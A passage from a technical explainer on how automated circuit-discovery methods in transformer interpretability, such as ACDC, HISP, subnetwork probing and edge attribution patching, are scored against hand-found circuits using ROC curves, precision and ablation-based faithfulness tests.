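Conmy and colleagues instead join the points with what they call pessimistic segments, which they take from Tom Fawcett's 2006 introduction to ROC analysis. The curve stays flat from one point until it is directly below the next, then steps up. This is the correct curve if all the wrong edges between two points come before any of the right ones. In the example, the curve stays at 0.25 until the false-positive rate reaches 0.17, then rises to 0.75 and stays there for the rest of the plot. The area under it is 0.25 × 1/6 + 0.75 × 5/6, or 0.67.

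Any ranking that agrees with the two circuits has an AUC of at least 0.67 and at most 0.96. The pessimistic rule assigns the lowest possible value, so it never gives a method a higher score than its circuits justify. However, the score then depends on how many circuits the method returned. The full ranking scored 0.79 and the two circuits cut from it scored 0.67, although the method was equally good at telling edges apart. Similarly, running ACDC at more thresholds can raise its AUC but never lower it.

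The rule also changes the AUC expected from random guessing. A method that returns a single circuit made of a random half of the edges has expected true and false positive rates of 0.5, which puts it on the diagonal of the plot. Straight lines through that point give an area of 0.5, but pessimistic steps give 0.25. When a method has only a few points, an AUC somewhat below 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that it is worse than guessing. AUCs for identical circuits can also differ between papers that fill the gaps between points differently.

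A second convention favours ACDC. Conmy and colleagues draw the curve only through the Pareto frontier, the points that no other point beats on both true-positive and false-positive rate. Runs can fall off this frontier because ACDC's circuits are not always nested, so a larger circuit can have fewer reference edges than a smaller one. Suppose a third run in the ten-edge example returned two Rs and two Ns. Its true-positive rate of 0.5 is lower than that of the four-edge circuit above, and its false-positive rate of 0.33 is higher, so it does not affect the area. A user without a reference circuit would not know which runs to discard.

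### Scoring edges or scoring nodes

Researchers can apply the same definitions to nodes instead of edges. The answer key then has a label for each component, and the two rates count components. Conmy and colleagues report both edge-level and node-level scores. HISP and subnetwork probing select nodes, so edge-level scoring penalises them for connections they could not leave out. Conmy and colleagues therefore consider node-level scoring fairer to those two methods and less suitable for ACDC.

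On the IOI answer key, a method can make no errors on nodes and still include hundreds of wrong edges. Suppose it selects exactly the right components: the 26 heads with their queries, keys and values, the 12 MLP layers, the embeddings and the logits. If it then includes every edge between them, it returns 1,848 edges, of which 1,041 are in the reference and 807 are not. Many of the extra edges join heads that have no arrow between them in the diagram, such as a duplicate token head and a name mover.

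Node-level scoring cannot detect that error. It gives a perfect score to any method that finds the right heads, even if the method connects them wrongly, and how the heads pass information to one another is a large part of what Wang and colleagues set out to explain. Edge-level scoring does count the 807 wrong edges, but they barely lower the score. The model has so many other edges that the false-positive rate is only 0.025, and the AUC is still about 0.975 with pessimistic steps, even though 44 percent of the edges in the returned circuit are wrong.

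## Scores on the hand-found circuits

Conmy and colleagues built these answer keys to score three search methods: ACDC, HISP and subnetwork probing. They ran each on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, and on two tiny transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into model weights.

Each task needed a set of prompts and a corrupted version of each prompt. The 50 IOI prompts came from a single template, in which one of two people at a store gives the other a bottle of milk. The corrupted versions replace the names with three unrelated ones. The 100 Greater-Than prompts came from the original study, and their corrupted versions start the war in a year ending in 01, so almost any ending is late enough. The corrupted Docstring prompts have random argument names in both the function definition and the documentation.

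The tests differed in three ways. Each search was set to preserve either the full output distribution, measured by KL divergence, or the task's own metric, such as the logit difference. Cut edges could carry corrupted activations or zeros. The final score could count edges or nodes. The Tracr models don't output probabilities over words, so KL divergence doesn't apply, and their searches always use the distance from the correct output.

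### KL divergence and corrupted activations

Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence with corrupted activations. With those settings the areas under the ROC curves were as follows.

| Task | Scored on | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | edges | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| IOI | nodes | 0.880 | 0.668 | 0.842 |
| Greater-Than | edges | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| Greater-Than | nodes | 0.890 | 0.642 | 0.827 |
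| Docstring | edges | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| Docstring | nodes | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.928 |

ACDC came first in every row. Node scoring was meant to be fairer to the two methods that select nodes, but it helped them little here. HISP's score fell on two of the three tasks, while subnetwork probing's rose by about 0.02 on two and fell slightly on the third.

In one IOI run on a coarser graph, ACDC kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues found. It missed the negative name movers, which push against the right name. These appeared when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold until 443 edges remained, but so did several heads from outside the circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. On Docstring, ACDC's 34-edge circuit contained five of the eight hand-found heads. It also contained head 1.0, which the original researchers had added to their circuit later to improve its performance.

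A high IOI score is easier to reach than it looks. Of the 1,041 edges in the answer key, 780 begin or end at an MLP layer, and the whole graph has only 3,402 such edges. Suppose a ranking ignores the prompts and the model's weights and lists these 3,402 edges first, in random order, followed by the rest, also in random order. After the MLP edges, its true-positive rate is 0.75 and its false-positive rate is 0.08, which gives an AUC of about 0.83 for the full ranking. That is higher than the IOI edge scores of HISP and subnetwork probing, and only 0.04 below ACDC's.

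The comparison is a little unfair because this ranking uses knowledge of how Conmy and colleagues built the key, which the search methods lacked. The methods may still have revealed something about IOI, and the nine correct heads suggest that ACDC revealed a good deal. But an edge score of 0.8 on this key is weak evidence that a method has found the heads that pick out and copy the name. The Docstring model has no MLP layers, so its scores do not have this problem.

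The searches are also less independent of the answer keys than the word "recovery" suggests. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by patching activations and comparing outputs, and ACDC automates nearly the same procedure with nearly the same corrupted prompts. A high score is therefore good evidence that the automation works but weaker evidence that the circuit is right, because a blind spot in patching would affect both the search and the answer key.

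### One change of setting

ACDC loses its lead when the settings change. The next table gives edge scores with one setting changed and the other left as recommended.

| Task | Change | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | task metric | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |
| IOI | zeros | 0.539 | 0.792 | 0.486 |
| Greater-Than | task metric | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 |
| Greater-Than | zeros | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.163 |
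| Docstring | task metric | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 |
| Docstring | zeros | 0.906 | 0.805 | 0.428 |

On IOI, using either the task metric or zeros drops ACDC from first place to well below HISP. On Greater-Than, the task metric cuts its score almost in half. Its score holds up only on Docstring, and even there zeros gave worse individual circuits. For example, with the logit difference as the metric and a threshold of 0.067, ACDC kept 98 edges with corrupted activations and 177 with zeros, and the larger circuit's output was much further from the full model's.

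The ranking of the methods depends on both the metric and the choice of tasks, according to averages computed from the paper's table. Over all five tasks, with KL divergence wherever it applies, ACDC averages 0.717, HISP 0.709 and subnetwork probing 0.657. With the task metrics, ACDC comes last with 0.580, behind HISP at 0.724 and subnetwork probing at 0.636. ACDC's lead with KL divergence is tiny because it did badly on one of the Tracr models (with zeros it recovers both perfectly). On the three language tasks alone, it averages 0.901, and subnetwork probing is second with 0.855.

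Components that work against the right answer, such as negative name movers, cause some of the trouble with the task metric. When ACDC uses the logit difference as its metric, it cuts an edge unless the cut lowers the logit difference by more than the threshold. Cutting an edge from a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so ACDC always makes the cut, and it never found these heads with this metric at any threshold. Some of the IOI circuits found this way had a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

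This can't be the whole explanation. The two negative name movers account for less than a tenth of the edges in the IOI answer key, so placing all of those edges last would lower the score by less than 0.1, but ACDC lost 0.28. Conmy and colleagues also tried a rule that keeps any edge whose removal changes the logit difference much in either direction. That rule should keep the negative heads, but it did even worse on IOI. A likelier cause is that the logit difference rises and falls during a run, so how important an edge appears depends heavily on what ACDC has already cut.

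HISP looks steadier than the other two methods, but there are reasons to be cautious about its scores. With the task metric, its scores for corrupted activations and for zeros agree to three decimal places on all five tasks, for both edges and nodes. The two settings use different formulas, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The same results probably ended up in both tables, in which case they don't show how sensitive HISP is to this choice. The KL scores are also puzzling. HISP takes its gradient on the clean run, as EAP does, so every component should score zero by the argument that rules out KL divergence for EAP.

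Conmy and colleagues acknowledge all this, calling ACDC "not a very robust method". They prefer KL divergence partly because it recovered several known circuits. That is a sensible use of known circuits, but the first table therefore reports the setting that had already done well on them. Someone who studies a new behaviour has no known circuit to help them choose a setting, and the recommended one may be wrong for that behaviour, as corrupted activations were for the Tracr models.

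### EAP against ACDC

Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the three language tasks. They ran ACDC once with KL divergence and once with the task metric, while EAP could use only the task metric. EAP had the highest AUC on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. They based their conclusion that EAP beats all earlier methods on both its accuracy and its much lower use of computation.

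On IOI, only six edges from outside the reference circuit had an EAP score beyond 0.25 in either direction, so a score that large was a reliable sign that an edge belonged to the circuit. The edges that stood out most start at the name movers and negative name movers, the heads that write the answer. Edges from the earlier classes (previous token, duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads) had scores centred on zero, which makes them harder to tell from the thousands of edges that don't matter. EAP therefore finds the last step of the mechanism more easily than the earlier steps. Unlike ACDC with the task metric, it has no difficulty with negative name movers, because it ranks edges by the absolute value of the score.

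Syed and colleagues also compared EAP's scores on Docstring with those from exact patching and found poor agreement. A straight-line fit between the two sets of scores explained only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27). Its slope was 0.531, which they took to mean that EAP's estimates are about twice the true effects.

Syed and colleagues then took the worst outliers and moved each edge's value gradually from clean to corrupted. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the starting point exaggerated the total effect. All of these edges came from the model's embeddings. They suggest that the model responds oddly because it never normally receives a blend of two embeddings as input.

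Since EAP is fast but rough and ACDC is slow but measures real effects, they also ran EAP on Docstring to remove most of the edges, then used ACDC to search the rest. Some of the combined circuits had better true-positive and false-positive rates than EAP alone could reach. The gain is plausible, because ACDC can remove edges that EAP overrates. But the result comes from one small model, and the combination has two thresholds to adjust instead of one. Choosing the best of many threshold pairs by comparing them with the known circuit would probably make the combination look somewhat better than EAP alone, even if ACDC added little.

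### How a rough estimate can give a good ranking

An approximation can recover circuits better than a method that measures the effects directly because, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), recovery depends on the order of the edges and not on the size of their scores. If EAP doubled every effect exactly, the ranking would still be perfect. R squared is also sensitive to a few extreme points, and the outliers that Syed and colleagues examined were all of one kind. These points show that a good ranking is possible with an R squared of 0.27, but they don't rule out a bad one.

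In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the rankings of attention heads, rather than edges, from attribution patching (the approximation behind EAP) and exact patching in several models. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. This means the two methods put from about two thirds to about 86 percent of all pairs of heads in the same order.

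The agreement was much better at the top of the list, where it matters most for a circuit. On IOI in GPT-2, attribution patching found 95 percent of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects. It missed head 4.11, one of the two previous token heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. This head had the seventh largest exact effect, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A search that kept only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have lost a step in the known mechanism.

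EAP may do better than ACDC, rather than nearly as well, because the answer keys include every edge between two connected groups, whether or not it matters separately. ACDC looks for a small sufficient set of edges. Once it has kept one of several edges that do similar work, it can cut the others, and each of those cuts counts as a miss. EAP scores every edge in the intact model, so similar edges tend to get similar scores and enter the circuit together. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the way the keys were made. If it is right, some of ACDC's misses occur because ACDC and the keys use different criteria for what belongs in a circuit.

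The scoring procedure may also help EAP, because EAP ranks all edges while ACDC gives one circuit per threshold. If the procedure fills the gaps between ACDC's points with pessimistic steps, it lowers ACDC's area under the curve for reasons unrelated to which edges ACDC selects.

### Later papers and their own counts

Several later papers report better recovery of the same three circuits. They score different things, so their figures can't be compared with the ones above.

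O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, use a sparse autoencoder instead of patching. They train this small network to compress the outputs of the attention heads on ten prompts, half clean and half corrupted. The autoencoder gives each head's output on each prompt an integer code, and a head counts as part of the circuit if many of its codes occur only on clean prompts. The method takes seconds, and it had a higher AUC than ACDC, HISP and subnetwork probing everywhere except on Docstring edges, where ACDC did better. It also found both negative name movers.

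However, the baselines in that comparison are averages over KL divergence and the task metric. For ACDC on Greater-Than edges, this means averaging something like 0.853 and 0.461, so a method can beat the average and still score below ACDC at its recommended setting. O'Neill and Bui also use "edge-level discovery" for a different test. They count how often pairs of heads produce particular codes together, but then convert the counts into a score for each head, so the final output labels heads and doesn't identify which connections between them belong to the circuit.

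Contextual decomposition, as used by Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, splits a head's output into its average over corrupted prompts and its deviation from that average. It carries the two parts separately through the rest of the network, with a rule for each operation, and measures the deviation's share at a target. The search starts with the model's output as the target, selects the heads with the largest share, makes those heads the next targets and repeats. Each round also prunes heads whose removal improves the circuit.

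They report an average AUC of 97 percent over the three tasks, with EAP slightly behind on IOI and Greater-Than. They credit much of their method's advantage to negative and backup name movers, which it finds because it measures the size of a contribution and ignores its sign. For every method compared, the score covers only attention heads. In GPT-2 Small that leaves 144 items to classify, compared with 32,923 in the edge-level test, and none of the 780 MLP edges in the IOI key are counted. The curve comes from varying how many heads the search keeps in each round, from the top 10 percent to the top 1 percent, so the AUC also depends on how the rest of the curve is filled in.

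The answer keys also changed. The Greater-Than list that Hsu and colleagues used has eight heads and leaves out the three first-layer heads in the published circuit. Their Docstring list keeps heads 0.2 and 0.4, which Conmy and colleagues had removed. According to O'Neill and Bui, that removal followed runs of ACDC, HISP and subnetwork probing as well as manual checks. If so, the search methods helped correct the key they were then scored on, and ACDC's 0.982 on that key is slightly inflated. Hsu and colleagues' Docstring circuit also omits the two heads, and both count as misses under their key.

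*S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, September 2026) learns a mask over attention heads and individual MLP neurons, and at the same time sorts the nodes it keeps into those that mainly pass information along and those that transform it. The paper does not use a ROC curve. For IOI, it gives the percentage of the known circuit's nodes that appear among the 50, 100, 150 or 200 nodes a method selects. On this measure, S3martCirc did about as well as exact activation patching of one node at a time and better than the other methods tested, which included attribution patching with and without integrated gradients. On a second task, predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym, S3martCirc found four of the eight heads in the hand-found circuit.

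This measure doesn't penalize extra nodes, so a method that selected all 26 IOI heads and 174 irrelevant neurons would score 100 percent. A selection of 50 has room for all 26 heads, so any missing head is a real miss, though Zheng and colleagues write that GPT-2 has too many nodes for a perfect score to be achievable. The test also wasn't blind. They tried several weightings of the two parts of their training objective, and the one they used for IOI also recovered the largest share of the known circuit. It gives three quarters of the weight to KL divergence and the rest to correct answers. Results were much worse with KL divergence alone, which had worked best for ACDC on the same task.

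The same method's score on the same circuit depends on how it is measured. ACDC's node-level AUC on IOI was 0.880 in the 2023 experiment. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), where every method had to return the same number of nodes, ACDC found only 2 of 15 IOI heads.

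## What a ROC score rewards and what it misses

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes a method's results across its entire sweep of settings, so it can be used to compare methods with unrelated settings, such as ACDC's threshold and subnetwork probing's penalty. A method scores high by ranking reference edges above all other edges, and one lucky threshold can't produce a high score.

The AUC also counts every misplaced pair of edges equally. On the IOI answer key, moving a reference edge up past 100 wrong edges raises the AUC by about 0.000003, whether the edge moves from 150th place to 50th or from 30,150th to 30,050th. Only the first move matters to someone using the ranking, because it can bring the edge into a circuit small enough to study.

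### Five percent of a large number

Only about 3 percent of the edges in the IOI graph belong to the reference circuit, so a low false-positive rate can still mean a lot of wrong edges. The share of a method's selected edges that are right is its precision:

precision = reference edges selected / all edges selected

Suppose a method finds 80 percent of the 1,041 reference edges, with a false-positive rate of 5 percent on the other 31,882 edges. About two thirds of the edges in its circuit are then wrong. The same rates give an even lower precision on the Greater-Than key, which has only 262 edges.

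| Answer key | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Right edges | Wrong edges | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 80% | 5% | 833 | 1,594 | 34% |
| IOI | 80% | 1% | 833 | 319 | 72% |
| Greater-Than | 80% | 5% | 210 | 1,633 | 11% |
| Greater-Than | 80% | 1% | 210 | 327 | 39% |

The AUC differs little between the two IOI rows. Because the curve never falls, a method that reaches 80 percent at a false-positive rate of 5 percent has an AUC of at least 0.76, and one that reaches it at 1 percent has an AUC of at least 0.79. These minimums differ by only 0.03, even though most of the edges in the first circuit are wrong and most in the second are right. Circuits with a false-positive rate above 5 percent take up 95 percent of the plot's horizontal axis, yet each contains more wrong edges than there are edges in the whole IOI key.

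### Precision as an alternative

A common remedy is to plot precision against recall (another name for the true-positive rate). Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots can mislead readers when one class is much rarer than the other. Biologists who reconstruct networks have the same problem. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026), which infers connections between real neurons, reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) alongside the AUC because fewer than a tenth of the possible connections exist.

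*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the rarity of positives is not by itself a good reason to switch from AUC to AUPRC. It proves that correcting two neighbours ranked in the wrong order raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more if they are near the top.

The ten-edge ranking from earlier, R N R R N N R N N N, shows the difference. Its AUC is 0.79. Its average precision, a standard way to compute the AUPRC by averaging the precision at each R, is 0.75. Swapping either the second and third edges or the sixth and seventh raises the AUC to 0.83. The first swap raises average precision to 0.83, but the second raises it only to 0.77.

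The better measure therefore depends on what the ranking is for. Precision suits researchers who want to interpret a circuit, because they look at the top of the list and each wrong edge there wastes their time. Someone who uses EAP to discard most of the graph before a slower search is more concerned about losing reference edges, because the slower search can't recover them. A few thousand extra edges do little harm at that stage.

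Precision also has drawbacks. A random ranking has an average AUC of 0.5 on any key, but its precision is about 3 percent on the IOI key and 0.8 percent on Greater-Than, so precision scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable. McDermott and colleagues also show that the AUPRC can favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. In the IOI key, about 23 percent of the edges that begin or end at an MLP layer are in the reference, compared with 0.9 percent of the rest. Switching to the AUPRC could therefore give even more weight to the MLP edges, which the original study did not examine in detail.

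A simpler option is to keep as many top-ranked edges as the reference contains, which is 1,041 for IOI. Precision and recall are then equal because the selection and the reference have the same number of edges. Geng and colleagues similarly compare circuits at the reference's edge count. *Biological Regulatory Network Inference through Circular Causal Structure Learning* (2025), a paper on gene networks, compares this precision with that of randomly chosen edges, which makes results easier to compare across tasks.

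Another paper on gene networks, *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?* (2026), cuts the ranking at the same point and then sorts the wrong edges by type, since two methods with the same overall score may fail in different ways. For circuits, it would be useful to separate wrong edges between two heads in the circuit from wrong edges that lead to unrelated heads. The first kind means the method found the right heads but connected them wrongly.

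Recent circuit papers use both approaches. *IBCircuit* (2026) still draws a ROC curve over nodes with pessimistic steps, and its circuits contain 10 percent of the nodes, then 20 percent, and so on. The order of nodes within the top tenth therefore doesn't affect the score, although a researcher would examine those nodes first. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead reports precision at fixed cutoffs. Its method looks for patterns that gradients share across paraphrases of a prompt, and the ten heads it ranks highest are all in the IOI circuit, which is 100 percent precision. But those ten are only 38 percent of the circuit's 26 heads, so a short list can have perfect precision and still miss most of the mechanism.

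### The 68 correct edges

ACDC's best-known result is a case of this kind. Conmy and colleagues report in their abstract that ACDC selected 68 edges for Greater-Than, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The precision is 100 percent, and luck can't explain it, since 68 edges chosen at random would include about 0.5 reference edges on average. But the reference circuit has 262 edges, so the recall is only 26 percent. The recall would be 100 percent if one counted component types instead of edges, because ACDC found all five types in the circuit.

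That run used the task's own metric, the probability difference, with a threshold of 0.01585. Over a sweep of thresholds with this metric, ACDC's AUC on Greater-Than was only 0.461. Both results can hold because the 68-edge circuit is a single point on the ROC plot, at a false-positive rate of 0 and a true-positive rate of 0.26. The rest of the area depends on how many false positives ACDC adds as it recovers the other 194 reference edges.

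If a method ranked those 68 edges first and all the others at random, its AUC would average 0.63. ACDC scored lower, probably in part because the metric and the scoring rule interact. With this metric, ACDC cuts an edge whenever the cut raises the probability difference, however low the threshold is. Some reference edges may therefore be missing from every circuit in the sweep, and the pessimistic steps count missing edges as ranked last. A curve that stayed flat at 0.26 would have an area of 0.26, so the larger circuits can have added only about 0.2 to ACDC's score.

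The 68 edges would be a good starting point for someone who wanted a few reliable connections to investigate. But that person would have to choose the threshold without a known circuit to check against, and the low AUC indicates that other thresholds may give much worse results.

### What a yes or no label leaves out

Even a perfect AUC would reveal little about how a circuit works, because the answer key records only whether each edge belongs to the circuit. It omits, for example, the size of an edge's effect. Missing the edge from name mover head 9.9 to the logits, which helps write the answer, lowers recall by 1/1,041, the same as missing an edge between two early MLP layers.

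The labels also don't record what each component does. Head 9.9 raises the logit of the right name and negative name mover head 10.7 lowers it, but their edges to the logits have the same label. Conmy and colleagues treat finding the subgraph as one step, after which researchers still have to form and test hypotheses about what each node does. The AUC measures only how well a method finds the subgraph.

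The labels also don't specify where in the prompt an edge matters. A method gets full credit for the edges of a duplicate token head even if it selected them for their effect at a position other than the second "John".

Haklay and colleagues show that ignoring positions can also make the ranking itself worse. If an edge has a score of 100 at one position and −100 at another, a method that adds the scores before taking the absolute value gives it a total of zero. The edge then drops to the bottom of the ranking despite its large effect at both positions, which lowers recall. Adding scores can also lower precision, because an edge with small effects at many positions may rank above an edge with a large effect at only one.

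To measure cancellation, they used EAP to rank the edges of GPT-2 Small on IOI twice, taking absolute values before summing over positions in one ranking and after summing in the other. The top 1 percent of the two rankings differed in 17.1 percent of their edges, compared with 3.9 percent for rankings made in the same way from different sets of prompts. A similar test for overestimated edges gave 17.5 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the control.

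Their own method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores every edge separately at each position. It also scores connections that run from one position to another through an attention head. To score each of these connections, PEAP replaces one key, value or query with its corrupted version, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient. The same position can have different roles in prompts of different lengths, so PEAP uses a schema that divides each prompt into labelled spans. For example, "war" in one Greater-Than prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject.

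On Greater-Than, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this gain comes from how edges are counted, because a circuit without positions must include each edge at every position. Haklay and colleagues evaluated the circuits by how well they reproduced the model's behaviour, not against an answer key with positions. Their results are good evidence that positions matter, but don't show how much better PEAP would be at recovering the hand-found circuits.

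### Negative heads

Some parts of a circuit are hard to find at any useful threshold. ACDC never found the negative name movers when its metric was logit difference. With KL divergence, it found them only in the 443-edge circuit, which also contained many undocumented heads. Conmy and colleagues used a threshold of 0.00398 for that run, about 14 times lower than the 0.0575 they used for the run that found nine correct heads.

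In the first run, each cut to the negative heads' edges must have raised the divergence by less than the threshold. The order of the cuts may also matter. Once ACDC has cut some helpful edges, the circuit favours the right name less than the full model does. Cutting an edge that works against that name can then bring the output closer to the full model's, and ACDC accepts every such cut.

This failure has little effect on the AUC because few reference edges connect to the two negative heads. But a user who kept only the top-ranked edges would not see that part of the model makes the right answer less likely.

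### OR gates

Methods can also miss redundant parts of a circuit. In the toy OR gate that Conmy and colleagues built, ACDC and subnetwork probing each found only one of the two inputs, and HISP found neither. HISP relies on the gradient, which is zero here because a small change to either input has no effect while the other is active.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the direction of patching. Most searches use noising, which puts corrupted values into a clean run. In an OR gate, noising one input changes nothing because the other input keeps the gate on. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run, where both inputs are off, so restoring either input turns the gate on and both show an effect. An AND gate needs both inputs, so noising finds both, while denoising one at a time finds neither.

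| How the inputs combine | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| OR: either input is enough | no effect | full effect |
| AND: both inputs are necessary | full effect | no effect |
| Sum: each input adds its own part | partial effect | partial effect |

They therefore search in both directions and combine the results. Edges that appear only with noising belong to AND gates, edges that appear only with denoising belong to OR gates, and edges that appear with both contribute separately. This works only if the two searches produce circuits of about the same size, because otherwise the extra edges in the larger one look as if they belong to a gate.

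They tested the combination with ACDC, EAP and a third method, Edge Pruning, on GPT-2 Small. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model's performance more than removing an ordinary noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for EAP, which fits the prediction that its gradient misses OR inputs completely. But the combined circuits were no better than the ordinary ones at reproducing the model's behaviour when run alone. A circuit with only one input of an OR gate still works well enough, so this test can't reveal the missing input.

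Chen and colleagues compared the OR gates that ACDC found on IOI with the published circuit. Nearly all the inputs to a given gate came from heads with the same function, which suggests that OR gates often act as backups. The input that ACDC keeps may therefore be no more important than the one it cuts.

The reference circuit could also be missing an input. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) notes that the researchers who found circuits by hand also tested one ablation at a time without considering interactions. Suppose they found only one input to an OR gate, and a search method finds only the other. The method is then charged with a miss and a false positive, even though the edge it found has the same function as the reference edge. If it finds both inputs, the extra one still counts as a false positive.

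### When a correct discovery counts as an error

In the Docstring results, for example, ACDC's 34-edge circuit includes head 1.0, which is not in the answer key, so every edge attached to that head counts as a false positive. But the researchers who found the circuit by hand had already noticed that the head was useful. Their original eight-head circuit chose the right argument name 42 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the full model. Adding head 1.0 raised the circuit's accuracy to 48 percent, the largest improvement they found from a single extra head.

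The original researchers had only switched whole heads on and off, so they did not know how head 1.0 connected to the rest. According to Conmy and colleagues, ACDC was the first to show where the head belongs in the circuit. ACDC therefore loses points for this finding, even though it adds something useful to what the original researchers knew.

The loss in AUC is small because Docstring has 1,340 edges outside the key, and each false positive raises the false-positive rate by less than 0.001. Precision is more sensitive, because in a circuit of 34 edges, each edge counted as wrong lowers it by about 3 percentage points. Measures that focus on the top of a ranking are better at detecting real errors there, but they also penalise a method more heavily when the key is wrong.

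The undocumented heads in the 443-edge IOI circuit could be errors or discoveries. AUC and precision cannot distinguish the two, so finding out would require further experiments on the heads.

### Searching a network with no circuit

Conmy and colleagues' search of the shuffled network, which they call a reset network, tests for false discoveries without needing a known circuit for comparison. Shuffling destroys the behaviour but preserves basic properties such as the average size of the activations.

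They ran this test on induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model should continue with "ley". The model was a two-layer transformer with 305 edges and no MLP layers. For comparison, they also ran each method on the trained network.

All three methods matched the original output much more closely with the trained network than with the reset one, which shows that they were using real structure. HISP and subnetwork probing also improved the match in the reset network, but only subnetwork probing did so with corrupted activations as well as zeros. This is plausible because subnetwork probing trains its mask to improve the match and can exploit accidental effects.

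Researchers can run this test on any behaviour, including one that no one has studied by hand. However, it detects only false discoveries, so a method that returned no edges would pass. It may also miss some false discoveries, because a search of a trained language model might mistakenly include parts of the model's many circuits for other behaviours. Shuffling destroys those circuits too, so a method could pass on the reset network and still make that mistake on the trained one.

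## Whether the hand-found circuits are the right answer

A correct hand-found circuit should at least perform the task when every edge outside it carries corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues ran this test on the three circuits they used as answer keys.

| Task | Measure | Full model | Answer key | KL divergence of key from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | logit difference | 4.11 | 3.24 | 0.44 |
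| Greater-Than | probability difference | 84% | 72% | 0.078 |
| Docstring | logit difference | 0.48 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

The hand-found circuits for IOI and Greater-Than keep about 80 to 85 percent of the model's preference for right answers. The Docstring circuit fails, with a logit difference of −1.6. This compares the right argument name with the highest-scoring wrong one, so some wrong name is typically about five times as probable as the right one.

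Size explains part of this failure, because a 34-edge ACDC circuit did about as badly, at −1.7. But a 98-edge ACDC circuit reached 0.32, while the 464-edge set that the original researchers tested reached only −0.62. A 258-edge ACDC circuit scored 0.58, with a KL divergence of 0.33. At most 37 of its edges can be in the key, so at least 86 percent count as errors, even though the circuit behaves far more like the model than the key does. Conmy and colleagues concede that the keys probably include unnecessary edges and leave out more important ones.

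### Six choices in an ablation experiment

These figures also depend on the measurement method. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders list six choices that anyone testing a circuit by ablation has to make.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | heads and MLP layers, separate queries, keys and values, or single neurons |
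| What to ablate | nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | another prompt's activation, an average, zero, or random noise |
| Token positions | all of them, or only specified ones |
| Direction | corrupted values into a clean run, or clean values into a corrupted run |
| Which parts to change | the circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, including those behind all three answer keys, and no two had made the same six choices.

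Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit by replacing whole heads with their averages at specific token positions, and found that the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the test with other settings. Ablating edges instead of heads gave much higher scores. Resampling gave lower scores than averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100 percent, which means the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the model did.

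A circuit's score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after taking percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Averaging first gives 2.5 out of 3, or 83 percent. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 200 and 60, which average 130 percent. Taking percentages first also gave substantially higher scores on the real data. Scores on single prompts varied so much that a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so the good average partly reflects large errors in opposite directions.

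Edge ablation on Docstring gave much better results with averages than with resampling. The original researchers had resampled whole heads, and they might have trusted their circuit less if they had resampled edges. Conmy and colleagues did resample edges, so the −1.6 reflects an unfavourable setting as well as a small circuit.

The third circuit in the comparison comes from Pythia-2.8B, a larger language model, and recalls which of three sports a named athlete plays. With resampling, its accuracy was zero. The corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement activations push the model towards a wrong answer. Accuracy was much higher with average activations, which don't have this effect. The zero accuracy doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, because they wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

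### The ablation is part of the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argue that for some of the choices, no setting gives the true score, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Zero ablation on IOI also removes information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. A circuit that works under zero ablation must therefore contain the parts that make the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that information in place, so the circuit needs only the parts that determine which name the model outputs.

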